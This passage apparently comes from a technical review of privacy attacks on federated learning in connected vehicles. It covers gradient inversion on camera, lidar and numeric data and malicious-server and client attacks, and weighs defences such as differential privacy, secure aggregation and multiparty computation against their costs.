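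Both sides found that more local training protects the client. They disagree mainly about how poor a reconstruction must be before it is harmless. The tissue images had an average LPIPS of 0.34, more than three times the level that Du and colleagues treat as unrecognisable, yet the volunteers recognised one in five. That threshold was set on tiny pictures and doesn't seem to apply to larger ones. However, Fan and colleagues scored each original against the reconstruction most like it, which an attacker without the originals cannot do.

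A car that sends an update after a single small batch is therefore within the range in which these attacks have worked, while one that trains for hundreds of steps on thousands of images is outside it. Limited memory favours small batches, but manufacturers can choose how long a car trains before it sends an update, so longer training is an easy protection.

### Camera images

These image experiments used small pictures of animals and objects, general photographs, portraits and medical images rather than full driving scenes, so their results apply only indirectly to road-facing cameras.

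Attacks that reconstruct training images may not recover readable number plates. When Du and colleagues tried to reconstruct pictures of clocks, they recovered the outline but not the time, and numbers and text disappeared from other pictures. The plate may also be unreadable in the training image itself. A plate 52 centimetres wide and 20 metres away is about 31 pixels wide in the MUSES camera's image, and about ten after software shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels. Even a perfect attack recovers only the shrunken image. The layout of the street is much larger, so a coarse reconstruction may be enough to recognise it.

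Images from cabin cameras are probably easier to recover from shared model updates. The driver's face fills much of the picture, as in the portraits that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed, and one car's images repeatedly show the same few people. Zhu and colleagues' attack also recovered recognisable features from MobileNet-v2, a small network suited to in-car computers. Those tests used a single image and a single local training step.

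### Lidar scans

In their ConcreTizer study, Kim and colleagues restored lidar scenes from a detector's intermediate features, which describe a single scan. A model update mixes the effects of every scan the car trained on, so the study does not show that an attacker can recover a scan from an update.

Detectors could still use the restored scenes, keeping 75.5 to 87.0% of their score on the original KITTI scans and 62.6 to 75.7% on Waymo's. Protecting the features lowered the detector's own precision. Rotating the points by one degree raised the restoration error by 47% but cut precision from 81.8 to 38.4. Keeping only a quarter of the points raised the error by 76% and cut precision to 63.4.

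Gradient inversion might be harder for lidar than for images. It searches for an input that would produce the shared gradient, and this search relies on small changes to the input causing small changes in the gradient. Many lidar detectors divide space into small cubes, and a point that crosses from one cube to the next changes the calculation abruptly.

### Numeric records

Numeric records are small, which helps the attacker, but a wrong reconstruction can look as plausible as a right one, like the car driving straight ahead in the example above. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that removes this uncertainty by testing its own results.

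In one attack, a malicious server changes the model's weights but not its structure. It gives the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different thresholds, which sorts the records into slices. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice between their thresholds. In the next round, the server divides that slice further and changes the weights of the last layer.

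The server can use the changed weights to tell whether a slice holds one record or several. If the slice holds only the record (20, 3), the server obtains that record times the model's error, which is (10, 1.5) when the error is 0.5 and (20, 3) when it is 1. Both results point in the same direction. If the slice also holds (10, −1), with errors of 1.5 and then 1, the server obtains the sums (25, 0) and then (30, 2). The direction has changed, so the slice contains more than one record and the server divides it again.

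Diana and colleagues tested their attack on 2,048 census records of people's income. It recovered all of them in 11 rounds, with no false records, and could confirm them all in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with its best setting. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. Diana and colleagues also tested house prices and smartphone movement data, which resembles a car's inertial readings more closely than the other data.

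The attack has not been shown on CAN or position data, but many intrusion detectors are small networks that take a short list of numbers, like the models attacked here. Repeated CAN messages would offer little protection, because identical records have the same direction and the server would recover them as one. In the main experiments, each client took one training step on all its data, which is less training than a car would normally do. The attack also assumes that the client doesn't examine the model, though a car's software could easily notice a thousand first-layer neurons with identical weights.

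Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning pose a different problem for the attacker. Each training record contains a state, such as speed and distance, an action, a reward and the next state. In a common type of model, the reward and the next state affect the gradient only through one number, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives the same number as a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5, so the attacker cannot use the gradient alone to distinguish the two cases.

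He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, add prior knowledge to the search for training records. They assume that the attacker has 0.3% of the training data, and use a model of how states follow from actions to rule out impossible records. They report that a server observing the updates could reconstruct records from control and driving tasks. The recovered next state partly reflects the attacker's model of driving as well as what the car recorded.

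### Other vehicles and known records

A participating vehicle could be an attacker, as well as the server. It can compare two successive versions of the shared model, and the difference is the combined update of all participants. Subtracting its own contribution leaves the sum of the others'. In decentralised training, it sees each neighbour's model separately.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, studied a client that sends manipulated updates to make other clients' data easier to reconstruct. Robust aggregation and added noise could both fail to stop it, and in some cases a defence made the reconstructed images 10 to 15% better than with no defence. This could happen with Krum, a robust aggregation rule, because the whole fleet receives the single update it selects, whereas averaging over 20 vehicles would mix that update with 19 others.

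Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Yue and colleagues describe attackers who only observe updates, and others who deliberately worsen the model's performance on the record and check whether training corrects it. If the attacker can link the update to a particular car, a positive result could place that car on a particular street. Property inference aims to learn a general feature of the data, which might be whether a car mostly drives at night.

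### What the defences cost

More local training reduces accuracy somewhat. In tests by Fan and colleagues, going from 1 to 12 local steps lowered it from about 90% to 85%, because the models adapted too closely to each client's data.

Compressing updates is another light defence on which the two sides also disagree. Du and colleagues rounded each number in the update to two bits, which stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most five points. Fan and colleagues found that with one local step, rounding coarse enough to stop FedLeak reduced the model's accuracy to 10%. Even with 12 local steps, protection against FedLeak reduced accuracy to around 50%.

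**Differential privacy** gives a formal guarantee. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results, it requires

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 100, the factor is about 10⁴³, which guarantees almost nothing. To meet the requirement, software clips the influence of each record and adds random noise.

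Weak noise can still stop known attacks. Fan and colleagues combined it with another defence and found that reconstructions still showed some content at ε of 1,000 or more, but not at 100 or less. They tested only one attack, so the same noise may not stop others. Strong noise reduces accuracy. They cite a ResNet-18 that reached only about 10% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 71.

Noise distorts the average update less when a trusted server adds it once than when each car adds its own. If each of 100 vehicles adds noise of size 1 to its update, the average carries noise of 0.1. If the server adds noise of size 1 to the sum of the updates, the average carries only 0.01. Protecting whole vehicles instead of single records also limits poisoning, since no car can then change the result much. But it limits how much the model can learn from a car with rare data, such as the only one that drives on ice.

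**Secure aggregation** hides each update and reveals only the total. Suppose vehicles A, B and C want to send 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one vehicle adds to its update and the other subtracts. A adds 7 and B subtracts it, C adds 4 and A subtracts it, and B adds 2 and C subtracts it. The server receives 3.2, −5.1 and 2.5. No single number reveals a vehicle's update, but the three add up to 0.6, the true total. If a vehicle loses its connection, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so a real protocol needs a way to recover them.

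FedLeak became much weaker when the server had access only to the sum of two clients' updates, and it failed with three clients. Fan and colleagues found that restricting the server to the sum added 702 seconds of computation per client and 794 seconds at the server in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds of local training. They measured this with one implementation on a network of roughly five million parameters. If computation time grew in proportion to model size, YOLOv8x would need more than two and a half hours per round.

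A malicious server may get around the protection. For the attack by Diana and colleagues, ten vehicles with 200 records each would be much the same as one client with 2,000. The server could then recover the records but would not learn which car they came from.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets the server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It requires heavy computation, and if every car has the same key, a server that obtains it from one compromised car can read all the updates. Fan and colleagues suggest encrypting only the 80% of entries with the largest values, because FedLeak recovered very little from the rest.

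**Trusted hardware** is a protected area of a processor that runs a fixed program and keeps its data hidden from the machine's owner. Cars can send it encrypted updates, which it decrypts and averages internally. This is faster than most cryptographic methods, but it requires trusting the chip's maker and the program, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections.

### Inspecting hidden updates

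Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but Krum, the trimmed mean, FedTrident and similar defences against poisoning require access to them. Zhu and colleagues note that the server then cannot check the updates for poisoning without further measures.

In the earlier example of 20 vehicles, 19 send 0.1 and the attacker sends −9.9. Under secure aggregation the server learns only the total, −8.0. It can detect that something is wrong but not which car to exclude. If the server discards such rounds, the attacker can stop training in any round that includes its car.

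| Defence | What the server receives | Can it check each vehicle's update? |
|---|---|---|
| More local training | The full update | Yes |
| Coarse rounding | A rough version of the update | Yes, less precisely |
| Noise added in the car | A noisy update | Yes, but noise can hide small manipulations |
| Secure aggregation | The total | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | An encrypted update | Not directly |
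| Trusted hardware | The combined model | Yes, inside the protected area |

Grouping is a simple compromise. The server divides 100 vehicles at random into 20 groups of five, uses secure aggregation within each group and takes the median of the 20 group averages. Five attackers can spoil at most five groups, which the median tolerates, but with five groups of 20 they could spoil every group. Groups of five would still have been large enough to stop FedLeak in the test above. However, the updates of honest vehicles in a spoiled group are wasted, and an honest vehicle's update from rare data may be diluted by its group's average and then ignored by the median.

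Cars can also attach a cryptographic proof that a hidden update stays within a length limit, which gives the same partial protection as clipping.

Multiparty computation goes further by running the check on hidden numbers. Each car splits its update into random parts and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Suppose a car's update is (0.8, 0.6) and it sends (5.3, −2.0) to one server and (−4.5, 2.6) to another. Neither part reveals the update. With FLTrust's reference of (1, 0), the servers calculate 5.3 and −4.5, which add up to 0.8, the weight FLTrust would give this update. The update stays private only as long as the servers don't combine their parts.

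Mia and Amini ran FLTrust under multiparty computation in their traffic-light study. FLTrust suits this approach because the servers know the reference, so each can do its share of the comparison alone. Measuring an update's length is harder because the servers have to jointly multiply hidden numbers, once for each parameter. For YOLOv8x, that means 68 million joint multiplications per vehicle in every round. Krum would need these multiplications for each pair of vehicles, and 100 vehicles make 4,950 pairs. The small network in the traffic-light study needs far fewer multiplications.

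Trusted hardware could run any of these checks on the readable updates and release only the combined model. Trusted hardware in the car could also confirm that the owner hasn't altered the training software.
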